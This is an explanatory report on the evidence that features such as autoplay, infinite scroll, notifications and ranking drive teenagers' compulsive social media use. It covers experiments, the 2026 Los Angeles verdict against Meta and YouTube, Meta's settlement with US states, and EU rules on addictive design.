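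The median break before the next recorded session was 3.4 hours. The app recorded only sessions longer than 15 minutes, so it would have missed someone who returned after one minute and scrolled for ten.

The feed remained endless throughout, so the study tests whether a stopping point helps, not how much longer people scroll because the feed is endless. Meinhardt and colleagues cite a closer test by Lee and others, who found 21 per cent less distraction when they disabled features such as infinite scroll. That test changed several features, so the reduction cannot be attributed to infinite scroll alone.

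### Turning off autoplay on Netflix

Netflix lets users turn autoplay off, which allowed a cleaner experiment. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) involved 76 American adults who watched Netflix at least three times a week, half of them aged 25 to 34. Half of the participants, chosen at random, turned autoplay off for 10 to 17 days. All participants then gave the researchers their Netflix viewing records, which also covered the six months before the study.

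Autoplay starts the next episode after five seconds unless the viewer turns it off, in which case they have to press a button. People without autoplay paused about 24 seconds longer between episodes than the control group, and their sessions were almost 18 minutes shorter. Sessions had previously averaged 56 minutes.

Participants without autoplay also watched 21 minutes less Netflix a day than the control group, after adjusting for earlier habits. Viewing rose in both groups once the study began, but it rose less without autoplay. The researchers think taking part in a study of Netflix made people watch more of it. To judge whether the difference between the groups was due to chance, they looked at how much each group's average had varied over the previous six months, before anyone was being studied. If people react differently to being studied, that method makes the result look more certain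 than it is. The result for session length is more convincing, because the control group's sessions stayed about as long as before.

Series accounted for 86 per cent of viewing time, so autoplay usually started the next episode of something the viewer had already chosen. Autoplay can evidently lengthen a session by removing a decision, even without an unpredictable reward. The effect may be smaller on TikTok, where the viewer still has to swipe to reach each video.

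Participants had mixed opinions of autoplay. Before the experiment, 62 per cent said they didn't like content to play automatically, although all of them had the setting on. Afterwards, about half of those who had turned it off planned to turn it back on, mostly for convenience, and about a third planned to leave it off. By the test Allcott and colleagues suggest, autoplay may therefore be addictive for some viewers and merely engaging for others. But participants chose without knowing how autoplay affected their viewing, and the researchers did not ask about regret.

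### A pause before the app opens

The phone app one sec makes people take a breath and confirm their choice before another app opens. TIME reports that in a six-week study of 280 people, one sec reduced use of their chosen app by 57 per cent. The magazine describes this as a fall in attempts to open the app, but the figure also reflects attempts that people abandoned. My Teens World's *Case Studies* reports that people abandoned about 36 per cent of their attempts, and that by the end they made about 37 per cent fewer attempts than in the first week. Someone who began with 100 attempts a week would therefore end with 63 and go through with about 40 of them, a fall of about 60 per cent, which is close to the reported 57 per cent.

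The fall in attempts is the better sign of a weakening habit, since a delay can block openings without affecting the urge to tap. However, this result compares people with their own first week, and those who install an app to help them cut down may well have cut down somewhat without it. According to one sec, the app collects data only from users who opt in. The app's developer and its lead scientist are two of the study's three authors.

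The best experiment with minors used a version of the same app, so the developer has a stake in this study too. In the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025), 269 iPhone users aged 13 to 17, 70 per cent of them girls, first used their phones normally for two weeks. The logs include counts of app openings, which the American research on checking lacked. The median teenager opened Snapchat 25 times a day, for an average of 1 minute 40 seconds each time, and TikTok about 20 times, for nearly six minutes each time. Use across all the apps averaged 3 hours 19 minutes a day.

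For the next four weeks, each teenager got one of three prompts, chosen at random. One group had to wait six seconds and then confirm that they wanted to open the app. Another had to say how long they planned to stay and got a reminder when the time was up. The third answered questions about their reasons and feelings, but only every fifth time they opened the app.

| Prompt | Time on social media | Number of sessions | Average session length | Prompts at which they backed out |
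| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six-second wait | 36% less | 59% fewer | 40% longer | 28% |
| Planning | 31% less | 38% fewer | 27% longer | 23% |
| Questions | No reliable change | 11% fewer | No reliable change | 14% |

These changes are relative to the first two weeks, and no group went without prompts. Comparing with the group that answered questions is fairer, because any change in the school term or the weather would have affected all three groups. The authority's published estimates imply that, relative to that group, the wait reduced time by about 31 per cent and planning reduced it by about 26 per cent, which are still large effects.

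The average session can get longer without anyone scrolling for longer at a time. Suppose a girl makes ten one-minute checks and has two 20-minute scrolls each day, an average of about four minutes per session. If she gives up eight of the checks, her average rises to ten and a half minutes. The prompts may mainly have removed brief checks like these. But TikTok use also fell by 51 minutes a day in the waiting group, which is too much to explain by a few missed checks.

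The planning group provides some evidence about stopping points. When their chosen time ran out, the teenagers closed the app in 43.5 per cent of cases, about twice as often as they had backed out at the start. But some would have stopped then anyway, and those who wanted to continue had to do a small task first. Planning helped teenagers with low self-control most, while the wait helped those with high self-control slightly more.

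Using social media less made little difference to how the teenagers felt. Their satisfaction with it didn't fall, and their wellbeing and fear of missing out didn't change reliably either, whereas one sec advertises improved life satisfaction. The waiting group felt slightly less that they overused social media (p = 0.024), but with 18 comparisons, at least one result that strong would appear about a third of the time even if nothing had changed. The planning group cut their use by almost an hour a day but felt no less that they overused it.

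The authority describes backing out as a possible sign of "immediate digital regret". This is a loose use of "regret", because someone who backs out before the first video can regret only the tap. The experiment therefore shows that a short delay reduces use, but not that it reduces regret about scrolling.

### Fading effects and willing volunteers

In the Danish experiment, the teenagers backed out most often on the first day and less often after that, but their total use stayed down for all four weeks. In a longer study of 1,039 people who used one sec for an average of 13 weeks, users occasionally took breaks from the prompts, which help only while they are switched on.

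The Danish teenagers were probably less determined to cut down than people who download one sec on their own. The researchers recruited them through a survey panel and schools, and offered a gift card worth about €54. But only 269 of the 400 recruits provided usable data, and the authority acknowledges that its volunteers may have been unusually receptive. *Disrupting Digital Habits Among Danish Adolescence* reports on the same 269 teenagers, so its 1.2 million recorded interactions don't independently confirm the findings.

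In 2023, TikTok introduced a default limit of 60 minutes a day for users under 18, who could enter a passcode to continue. Average use among teenagers fell only from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to company documents that NPR reported on in 2024. A TikTok executive also acknowledged that the videos it used to encourage breaks were not very effective.

TikTok's limit and the Danish planning prompt both let teenagers continue, so the option to override can't by itself explain the difference in their results. TikTok's prompt appeared after an hour of use and applied a limit the company had chosen, while the Danish prompt appeared before the first video and asked teenagers to choose their own. The Danish teenagers had also agreed to take part in a study. The available figures can't show how much each of these differences mattered.

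Stricter limits have other problems. *Social media restriction pilots* (2026), which the British government's technology department (DSIT) commissioned, followed 13- to 17-year-olds through a month of restrictions. Some had 15 minutes a day on each app, some had a curfew from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m., and others deleted the apps. Many reported better sleep and concentration, but some also felt cut off from friends who faced no restrictions. The 15-minute limit was the hardest to follow.

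These accounts come from interviews, and the researchers considered participants' preferences when assigning them to groups, so the pilots can't establish what the restrictions caused. Many British teenagers got around the restrictions by using tablets, laptops or old phones. The Danish app would have missed any similar behaviour, because it recorded only phone use, and only in apps that participants had linked to it.

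### Ranking the feed differently

In the autumn of 2020, researchers working with Meta gave some adult American users of Facebook and Instagram chronological feeds for three months, while others kept the algorithmic feed. People with chronological feeds spent substantially less time on the platforms. Feeds now contain many more recommended videos from strangers, but the experiment is still good evidence that ranking by predicted response can increase use.

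*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) provides newer evidence from Netflix. In a randomised test, about two months' worth of improvements to its recommendations raised the number of days on which people watched something by 0.21 per cent, which is less than half a day a year for someone who watches on 200 days. The paper also cites an estimate that returning to the main algorithm of ten years ago would reduce viewing days by 4 per cent, so small improvements can add up.

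Both results fit the argument that people stay because the feed offers more of what they like. A chronological feed doesn't rank posts by users' tastes and is probably no more predictable than an algorithmic one, yet people used it less. That counts against the claim that randomness alone keeps people scrolling. The results don't rule out a contribution from unpredictability, because changing the ranking changes both how many good items people see and how those items are spaced.

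### Likes and notifications

Instagram began hiding like counts for some users in 2019. In 2021 it made this optional, saying some people found it helpful and others found it annoying. According to company slides that became public that year, overall wellbeing did not change. Users in the test could still see the likes on their own posts, so hiding the counts mainly reduced comparison with others and left the reward for posting in place. The test is therefore poor evidence on whether likes make people check the app.

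In a randomised trial with 205 people, participants who turned notifications off for a week checked their phones as often as before and spent as much time on them. This gives little support to Anderson and Wood's recommendation to weaken habits by reducing notifications. Participants did feel that their checking was less habitual, which is another reason not to rely on people's own descriptions of their habits. They also became more afraid of missing out.

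Turning notifications off may prevent some checks by removing the prompt, but it may cause others, because a girl who expects a reply has to open the app to see whether it has come. One week may also be too short to weaken a habit that boredom or the sight of the phone can trigger.

Delivering notifications at set times makes their arrival predictable while keeping the information in them. In *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 237 people to receive notifications as usual, in batches or not at all. Those who got three batches a day felt more attentive, less stressed and more in control of their phones than those who got notifications as usual. People who got none had few of these benefits and felt more anxious.

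*Batching Notifications Can Improve Attention, Well-Being, and Productivity* presents its comparison as one between fixed and intermittent delivery of notifications. It is the closest of these trials to a test of unpredictable reward, but batching also reduced the number of interruptions. Getting no notifications reduced interruptions even further without the same benefits, which suggests that fewer interruptions don't fully explain the result, although missing messages might have cancelled out the benefit of quiet. Likes and replies also still arrived at unpredictable times, and anyone who opened the app between batches could find them.

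### Stopping points and unpredictability

Among these changes, a pause or a plan before opening an app has the best evidence for reducing minors' use over four weeks. The evidence on autoplay and ranking comes mainly from adults. Silencing notifications seems to affect how people feel more than how often they check. Three of the successful changes (the six-second wait, the planned limit and the Netflix button) bring back a decision that the app had removed. They work without changing how predictable the next video is.

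None of these trials varied only the unpredictability of rewards while keeping their number the same. The greyscale TikTok experiment didn't either, because it made every video duller. *WatchLens* (2026) describes a video site built for experiments that gives outside researchers a way to do this, because they can set the recommendations themselves. In its first case study, researchers kept the main feed, the pool of videos and the interface the same and changed only the recommendations on the page where a video plays. The change appeared to affect how long people watched a video and whether they went on to another. Researchers could use the same method to test whether scattering the good videos at random keeps people watching longer, and ask them afterwards whether they regretted the time.

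## The Los Angeles verdict and Meta's settlement with the American states

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury became the first to decide, in a social media addiction case, whether a company had harmed a particular person. The plaintiff, known in court as K.G.M., was a 20-year-old woman from Chico, California. She had sued Meta (which owns Instagram and Facebook), YouTube, TikTok and Snap (which owns Snapchat). TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial.

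### K.G.M.'s case

K.G.M. said she started watching YouTube at six and joined Instagram at nine, four years below its minimum age. She told the jury she had been on social media all day long as a child, and she blamed it for depression, a distorted view of her body and suicidal thoughts. Her lawyers sued over the platforms' features rather than particular posts or videos, arguing that infinite scroll, autoplay, algorithmic recommendations and notifications were addictive whatever content they delivered.

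K.G.M.'s case was a negligence case (*Woman Settles With Meta; She, Second Plaintiff Proceed to Trial vs. Snap*, 2026). A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and that failure harms someone, so she didn't have to prove that anyone at Meta or YouTube wanted to hurt her.

Anna Lembke, a Stanford psychiatrist who treats addiction, testified for K.G.M. that social media can be addictive in much the same way as drugs. Meta's lawyers answered that K.G.M.'s troubled family life explained her difficulties, and that none of her therapists had named social media as the cause. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, distinguished clinical addiction from problematic use. When K.G.M.'s lawyer told him she had once spent 16 hours on Instagram in one day, he said it sounded like problematic use. A careless design can harm someone who isn't addicted, so the jury didn't have to settle the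 scientific dispute over the word "addiction".

On 25 March the jury found Meta and YouTube liable and awarded K.G.M. $6 million, half as compensation and half as punishment. Meta's share was $4.2 million. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, reports that the company's 2025 revenue was $201 billion, or about $4.2 million every 11 minutes. The case mattered mainly as a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides judge what thousands of similar claims are worth.

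MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that a judge refused on 9 June to set the verdict aside. AP (2026) reported on 10 July that Meta had appealed.

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million. News coverage often pairs the two verdicts, but the New Mexico case was about Meta enabling the sexual exploitation of children on its platforms, so it is much less relevant to why teenagers find it hard to stop scrolling.

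### Company documents on rewards and control

Lawsuits have also brought out internal documents, which can show what employees believed about their products. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal published parts of Instagram's research on teenagers, in which a research manager told colleagues that teenagers often felt "addicted" and unable to stop themselves. Meta replied that some of the research drew on only 40 teenagers and was not designed to measure causes. The reply is fair, and the surveys of adult Instagram users showed that many more people feel addicted than have the symptoms. Even so, the research shows that Meta knew some teenagers felt they had lost control.

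A 2020 presentation by Instagram staff, which Massachusetts quoted in a 2023 complaint against Meta, comes closest to the slot-machine account. According to the presentation, teenagers' brains give them a hit of dopamine whenever they find something unexpected on Instagram. The staff were summarising popular neuroscience and had not measured anyone's dopamine, and recordings from dopamine neurons don't support the idea of a pleasurable "hit". The presentation is therefore evidence that some employees thought unpredictable content attracted teenagers, but it doesn't show that they were right or that anyone made the feed less predictable as a result. Meta said that complaints of this kind relied on selective quotes and cherry-picked documents.

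In 2024 NPR reported on internal TikTok documents, quoted in Kentucky's lawsuit, in which the company said that a user forms a habit after watching 260 videos. At eight seconds a video, that could take 35 minutes. Kentucky's investigators wrote that a user was then likely to become addicted, which is a much stronger claim than the figure supports. Habits, as laboratory researchers use the term, usually take long practice to form. People who watch 260 videos may tend to come back, but this could be because people who like the app both watch more videos and return more often, so watching that many need not have changed them. TikTok said that the complaint took outdated documents out of context.

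In Los Angeles, K.G.M.'s lawyer showed the jury emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, set goals for increasing the time people spent on its apps. Zuckerberg testified that the company had since dropped such goals. The emails show that Meta once deliberately tried to increase time spent, but a company can do that with better videos as well as with more tempting ones.

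### What the verdict establishes about causation

In a California civil case, the plaintiff has to show that her claim is more likely true than not, and nine of the 12 jurors have to agree. The defendant's negligence must have been a "substantial factor" in her harm, meaning more than a remote or trivial one, but it need not have been the only cause. A juror could therefore believe everything Meta's lawyers said about K.G.M.'s family and still find against the company.

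The verdict concerns one woman, K.G.M., so it doesn't show how often feeds harm teenagers or whether they do more harm than good on average. It also doesn't show which feature was responsible, since jurors could blame different features, such as notifications or autoplay, and still vote the same way. The jury didn't have to decide whether unpredictable rewards kept her scrolling or whether she simply liked the videos.

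Research on groups has the opposite limitation. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 girls would become depressed without social media and 150 do with it. Social media would account for 50 of the 150 cases, but nobody could tell which 50. If a court knew nothing else about a depressed girl, the chance that social media caused her depression would be one in three, too low for her to win. The chance exceeds one half only if social media more than doubles the risk.

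Few findings in this field are as large as that of Xiao and colleagues, who found that children whose addictive-use scores were rising had 2.14 times the risk of suicidal behaviour. If the whole difference were causal, which their study can't show, the chance that addictive use caused the behaviour in one affected child would be 1 − 1/2.14, or 53 per cent. K.G.M. needed evidence about her own history, so her win is weak evidence about other people.

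### Design and editorial choice

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 American law, protects websites from liability for what their users post. The trial judge in Los Angeles ruled that the law didn't apply because the claims concerned "product design and other non-speech issues". The New Mexico court reached a similar conclusion.

Mike Masnick disputes this distinction between design and content in Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026). He imagines an Instagram with the same infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications, but on which every video shows paint drying. Nobody, he says, would get hooked on it or sue. He argues that if the features do harm only through the content they deliver, a claim about design is a claim about content. He quotes the legal scholar Eric Goldman, who regards a platform's configuration as a publisher's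 decision about how to present other people's material and calls the distinction "illusory". Masnick also worries about small sites, because every forum has to sort its posts somehow.

The plaintiffs reply that they are suing over what the companies built. The paint-drying example shows that a feature needs appealing content to do harm, but not that the feature makes no difference. A slot machine that never paid out would attract nobody either, yet the speed of play still affects how much a gambler loses. In the Netflix experiment, turning autoplay off shortened sessions even though the same series were available.

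The plaintiffs' argument is weaker for ranking. A company can change autoplay and the timing of notifications without changing the videos, but a ranking algorithm determines which videos a viewer sees, which is close to what an editor does. Ranking may also affect viewing time more than the other features do, so the feature that matters most to the plaintiffs could be the hardest to separate from content.

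A small forum that lists its newest posts first would lose a negligence case only if listing them that way were careless and had harmed someone. It would still have to pay a lawyer to defend it, which is much of Masnick's point.

Meta also relied on Section 230 in a federal appeal. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order* (2026), the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals dismissed the appeal on 10 August and refused to stop a trial that several states were about to begin.

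### The Oakland trial and settlement

The states had sued Meta in October 2023. They accused it of designing features that drove compulsive use, misleading the public about the risks and collecting data from children under 13. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went to trial first, on 18 August 2026 in Oakland. In *The Meta social media trial*, Stanciuc (2026) notes that the jury was only advisory. Stanciuc also traces the often-repeated figure of $1.4 trillion in possible penalties to Meta itself, while California's lawyer had spoken of $193 billion.

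Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company cared about how often and how long people used its products, even at the expense of their mental health. Mosseri testified on 25 August. Engadget's *Legal experts say Meta's settlement puts YouTube, TikTok and Snap on notice* reports that he faced questions about his team's efforts to "limit" his access to data on teenagers' safety. The next day, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories.

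Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the settlement the day it was announced, and it took effect on 27 August, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). Meta denied all liability. Because the trial ended before a verdict, neither the judge nor the jury decided whether Meta's features had caused compulsive use.

Reports put the settlement at $17 billion to $18 billion. PPC Land calculates that the agreement guarantees $12.2 billion and could reach $17.2 billion, most of it in instalments over ten years. About $459 million of this settles an unrelated dispute over Facebook users' data. A separate settlement with Texas for more than $1 billion accounts for most of the remaining difference between the reported totals, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026).

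### What Meta has to change

The table gives the main terms for users under 18.

| Feature | What Meta has to do | Exceptions and limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Daily time | Stop access after two hours a day on Instagram and Facebook combined | Messaging, settings and videos of at least 22 minutes don't count |
| Night use | Block access from midnight to 6 a.m. | Messaging and settings stay available |
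| Pauses | Interrupt at 60 and 90 minutes of daily use, and show a notice after 15 minutes without a break | Meta may redesign the pauses |
| Notifications at night | Turn them off from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. | Urgent security notices |
| Notifications in school hours | Mute them from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on weekdays, mid-August to mid-June | Messages and security notices |
| Like counts | Hide them on the user's own posts and on other people's | A supervising parent can restore them |
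| Ranking | Offer a chronological feed of accounts the user follows | Home feed only, and the user has to choose it |
| Autoplay | Offer an easily found setting to turn it off | Optional, though a parent can enforce it |

The pauses and the chronological feed are due within four months of the settlement taking effect, or by late December 2026. PPC Land reports a six-month deadline, in late February 2027, for the product changes as a whole. There are therefore no results from these changes yet.

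Ortutay reports that Meta agreed to a "hard cap" on teenagers' daily time. Teenagers can't lift the cap, but a parent can, for a day, a week, a month or indefinitely. This is stricter than TikTok's 60-minute limit, which teenagers could override themselves, though how much stricter depends on how many parents agree to lift the cap.

Many teenagers will never reach the cap. American teenagers average at least 2.8 hours a day across all social media, so someone who divides her time between TikTok, Snapchat and Instagram may spend well under two hours on Meta's apps. The cap also doesn't prevent a 20-minute session that was meant to last two minutes. The Danish planning prompt more directly addressed such overruns, which people tend to regret.

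The notice after 15 minutes resembles the pop-up in the experiment on adult scrollers, but Meta's users won't have a financial reason to stop. The agreement requires the interruptions to become longer or more prominent, and Meta has to give an independent auditor data on how they work for heavy users. Those data could be useful to researchers, but without a comparison group they won't show how many teenagers would have stopped anyway.

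Muting notifications will probably reduce checking less than parents hope, since it made no difference in the week-long randomised trial. The school-hours rule also lets messages through, and a message from a friend is probably harder to ignore than a notification that a stranger has posted a video.

Hiding like counts goes further than Instagram's earlier test, in which people could still see the likes on their own posts. The experiments on posting suggest that teenagers may post a little less often once like counts are hidden, but not that they would scroll less.

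Critics have focused on what the settlement leaves unchanged. In *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026), Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University calls the optional chronological feed a missed opportunity, because few people change their default settings and users tend to dislike such feeds. She would have preferred a feed that users could tailor by choosing topics and people. Meta does have to ask teenagers every 90 days whether they want to switch, without favouring either answer, so more of them may switch than if they had to find the option in a menu. The Center for Digital Democracy objects in *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) that Meta still earns its money by selling young people's attention to advertisers. None of the terms that California's attorney general listed at the announcement ends infinite scroll or changes how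 unpredictably a feed delivers good videos.

Teenagers may also look for ways around the rules, and the simplest is to open TikTok instead. The two-hour limit covers all of a teenager's accounts, and Meta has to look for accounts that aren't openly linked. An interviewee in Harvard Gazette's *Will Meta settlement reduce physical, mental health risks for young users?* (2026) still expects that a determined teenager could get past the limits.

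Under the agreement, if Snap, TikTok and YouTube all accept equivalent limits, Meta's cap becomes one hour per app within the same two-hour total, and the night block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. If the richest of these companies also make comparable payments, Meta owes the states about $5 billion more. Shared limits could ease the fear of missing out that keeps some college students on these apps, because a teenager misses less at 11 p.m. if her friends are locked out too.

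### Later trials

The settlement doesn't cover claims by individuals or school districts. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) reports thousands of those lawsuits. The companies have so far kept most of the test cases away from juries. In May all four settled the first school-district case in the federal courts. In July a 15-year-old from Florida settled with YouTube, TikTok and Snap, then dropped his claim against Meta five days before the trial. *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta paid him nothing and that he was worried about going through a weeks-long trial.

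Jury selection in another Los Angeles case began on 28 October. The plaintiffs were an 18-year-old from Mississippi, known as K.D.B., and a 16-year-old known as S.J. They said addictive design had caused their depression, anxiety and eating disorders. Meta settled with K.D.B. on 30 October, which left Snap as the only defendant. Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reports that Snap settled with both on 2 November, before the jury heard any evidence.

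K.G.M.'s was therefore still the only individual's case to have reached a verdict. The settlements are poor evidence either way, since a company may pay to avoid bad publicity or another award, and a plaintiff may accept to avoid describing an eating disorder in public. In May, *Tech Oversight Project Statement on Big Tech’s MDL Settlement* (2026) gave January 2027 as the date for the next school-district trial, in a case brought by the Tucson Unified School District in Arizona.

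## Rules on addictive feeds in the European Union and the American states

A regulator can demand changes to a feature without waiting for a jury to decide whether it has harmed someone. The European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), enforces the Digital Services Act (DSA) against the largest platforms. The DSA requires these platforms to assess the risks their services create, including risks to minors, and to take effective measures against them. The law does not use the term "addictive design" (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), so the Commission has to argue that a feature such as infinite scroll creates a risk that the company failed to assess or reduce.

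### Three preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta

On 6 February 2026, the European Commission announced its preliminary view that TikTok's design breached the DSA. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) cites infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender system. The Commission wanted TikTok to change the basic design of its service, for instance by disabling infinite scroll "over time", adding effective breaks, including at night, and adapting the recommender. "Over time" could mean phasing infinite scroll out, or switching it off once someone has scrolled for a while. Switching it off mid-session would resemble the interruptions that Meinhardt and colleagues tested on adults.

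The Commission drew on TikTok's risk assessments, internal data and answers to its questions, and on a review of research and interviews with experts, including some in behavioural addiction. The internal data may be the most valuable of these sources, because a platform can compare random groups of users with and without a feature, which outside researchers can rarely do. But the announcement gives no figures from these data, so readers cannot judge from it how strong the evidence is.

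According to the Commission, TikTok feeds the urge to keep scrolling by "constantly 'rewarding' users with new content". Despite the word "rewarding", this differs from the slot-machine account, because a constant reward is the opposite of a variable-ratio schedule. Each swipe on TikTok brings a new video, but only some of the videos are good. The Commission's explanation depends on the supply of videos never running out, and it would still hold if every video were equally enjoyable.

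On 10 July the Commission reached a similar view of Instagram and Facebook, which it had been investigating since 2024. Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026) reports that the Commission objected to infinite scroll and autoplay, and to Meta's weak protection of users' mental health, including children's. Less than seven weeks later, Meta's settlement with the American states left infinite scroll in place and only made autoplay easier to turn off. Those terms would probably not satisfy the Commission.

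The European Commission's complaint of 6 November was about how TikTok's main feed, "For You", recommends more of whatever a user interacts with. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes the result as a "rabbit hole", which can be harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Slot machines have no equivalent of this narrowing, which also makes the feed's subjects more predictable.

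None of these findings is a final decision. After a preliminary finding, the company can examine the Commission's file and reply. The Commission may then accept binding commitments from the company, or find a breach and fine it up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. Six per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue is about $12 billion. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) still described the TikTok finding as preliminary in late September, more than seven months after the Commission first announced it.

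### Night-time use and app openings as signs of compulsion

In February the Commission also accused TikTok of disregarding important indicators of compulsive use, such as how much time minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it.

Neither indicator measures what people intended, so neither can show by itself that their use is compulsive. Suppose one girl opens TikTok 40 times a day to answer friends, for half a minute each time. Another opens it once, at 10 p.m., meaning to stop at 10:30, and is still watching at 1 a.m. A count of openings would flag the first girl, who spends 20 minutes a day on the app and may be happy with that, while a measure of night-time use would flag the second.

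How often a teenager opens an app is probably a weaker indicator than night-time use. The median teenager in the Danish experiment opened Snapchat more often than TikTok but stayed on it for less than a third as long each time. In the North Carolina research, frequent checking overlapped only partly with addiction-like use. Night-time use suggests a specific harm, lost sleep, although a teenager on holiday may watch until two in the morning and sleep until eleven.

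Even a fairly good indicator of compulsive use would wrongly flag many teenagers. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 teenagers use an app compulsively, and 70 per cent of them are on it after midnight on most school nights, compared with 20 per cent of the others. Night-time use would then flag 35 compulsive users and 190 other teenagers, so about five in six of those flagged would be flagged wrongly.

However, a risk assessment does not have to diagnose anyone. If TikTok turned off autoplay for a random half of its teenage users and they spent less time on the app after midnight than the other half, it would know that autoplay keeps some teenagers up. It could also count how often teenagers dismiss time limits they set themselves. That would be closer to a measure of compulsion, because the limit records what the teenager intended.

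### What the KIDS Act would forbid

"Addictive design" still lacked a precise definition in March 2026, according to DSA Observatory's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* (2026). The Commission has since proposed two laws that use the term, the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) states that the term had never before appeared in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text, the parts that create legal duties.

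The European Commission published its *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* on 17 September. Article 9, as Galissaire summarises it, would ban designs "intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use" among minors on social media and video-sharing platforms. Because "likely" is enough, a regulator would not have to prove what the designers intended. "Excessive" is harder to define than "compulsive", since a regulator could consider two planned and enjoyable hours excessive even if they were not compulsive.

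The designs Galissaire lists from Article 9 are autoplay, endless feeds without meaningful breaks, notifications that pull minors back, rewards for posting or livestreaming, and benefits that users lose unless they return regularly. Autoplay and endless feeds remove a decision or a stopping point, and notifications act as cues. Snapchat's streaks seem to be a benefit that users can lose. Two friends keep a streak going by sending each other a photo or video every day, and it ends if either misses a day. The rule is predictable, so the pressure to return comes from the fear of losing the streak rather than from uncertainty about a reward.

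Unpredictable rewards are not on the list. A feed that paused for a meaningful break every 20 minutes could comply with the rule on endless feeds even if good videos still appeared just as unpredictably. The general ban might still cover unpredictable rewards, but a regulator would have to show that they are likely to encourage compulsive use, and no experiment has yet isolated their effect on scrolling.

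These duties would apply to every user unless the platform has established that the user is over 18. An adult who refuses an age check would therefore get the same protections as a teenager.

The proposal also sets age limits, which Dreyer explains in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*. Teenagers could open their own accounts from 15. At 13 and 14 they could have only a restricted account set up by a parent and limited to one hour a day. Parents could shorten that limit but not extend it, whereas Meta's American settlement lets them lift its two-hour cap. The European limit would apply to each service separately, so a 14-year-old with accounts on three apps could scroll for three hours a day. The proposal sets no age limit for watching without an account, as people can on YouTube. *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that platforms that break the rules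 would face fines of up to 6 per cent of turnover.

Dreyer points out that the proposal is almost entirely about design rather than content. National governments in the EU have traditionally judged whether particular content is suitable for children, but the Commission can regulate notifications and recommender systems under its single-market powers, because these features work in much the same way whatever the videos show. American plaintiffs also separate design from content, but they do it to get around Section 230. Masnick objects to the distinction on the grounds that nobody would get hooked on an Instagram full of drying paint. His objection has less force in the EU, where lawmakers need only show that a rule on design helps the single market, not that the design does harm without the content.

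### Evidence behind the European proposals

The Commission relied partly on advice from an expert panel backed by its president, Ursula von der Leyen. In July 2026 the panel published a 156-page report that recommended restrictions for children under 13. Schaefer (2026) reports in *Europe's plan to protect kids online goes beyond an age ban* that the panel also wanted to require platforms to prove their products safe for young users. This would reverse the burden of proof that K.G.M. faced in Los Angeles, which matters when evidence is scarce because whoever has to prove the point is likely to lose.

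The Commission also consulted children, parents and teachers, and used a 2026 study of children's experiences online, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Kids Act draft sparks widespread feedback push to reshape digital childhoods* (2026). Such sources are good for learning what troubles families but much less useful for working out whether autoplay or the recommender system is responsible.

The European Parliament had called for stronger protection in November 2025, by 483 votes to 82. Its *Protection of minors online* (2025) notes that 78 per cent of teenagers aged 13 to 17 say they check their devices at least hourly, including 46 per cent who do so almost constantly. These figures cover all device use, not just social media. Parliament also cited evidence on teenagers' habitual checking and the sensitivity of their brains. The scans in North Carolina found a link between the two but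 could not show which came first.

### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that would cover adults as well as minors. It would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices and add nearly twenty duties for digital businesses, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The Commission could fine companies up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover for the most widespread violations.

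Article 10 would ban interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. Lawyers often class addictive design as a "dark pattern", a design that steers people into choices they would not otherwise make. But addictive design does not always deceive people the way a hidden cancel button does. Most viewers know, for example, that autoplay will start another video.

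Several of the duties that protect minors concern money. Games and apps would have to switch off virtual currencies for minors until a parent approves them. Traders could not use profiling to target advertisements at people they know to be minors. The DSA already forbids this on online platforms, so the new rule would change little for TikTok.

In a public consultation before the proposal, the Commission described addictive designs as those that lead people to spend more time and money online than they meant to. The law firm Osborne Clarke reports that the Commission's examples included infinite scroll, autoplay and stories that soon disappear. The Commission's description is close to the intention-use gap, which predicted regret better than duration did among young adults. On its own, it would be too broad as a legal test, because an absorbing novel also keeps people up later than they intended.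 A regulator could narrow it by asking whether people exceed what they intended more with a feature than without it when the content is the same. The Netflix autoplay experiment made roughly that comparison, although viewers were not asked how long they had meant to watch.

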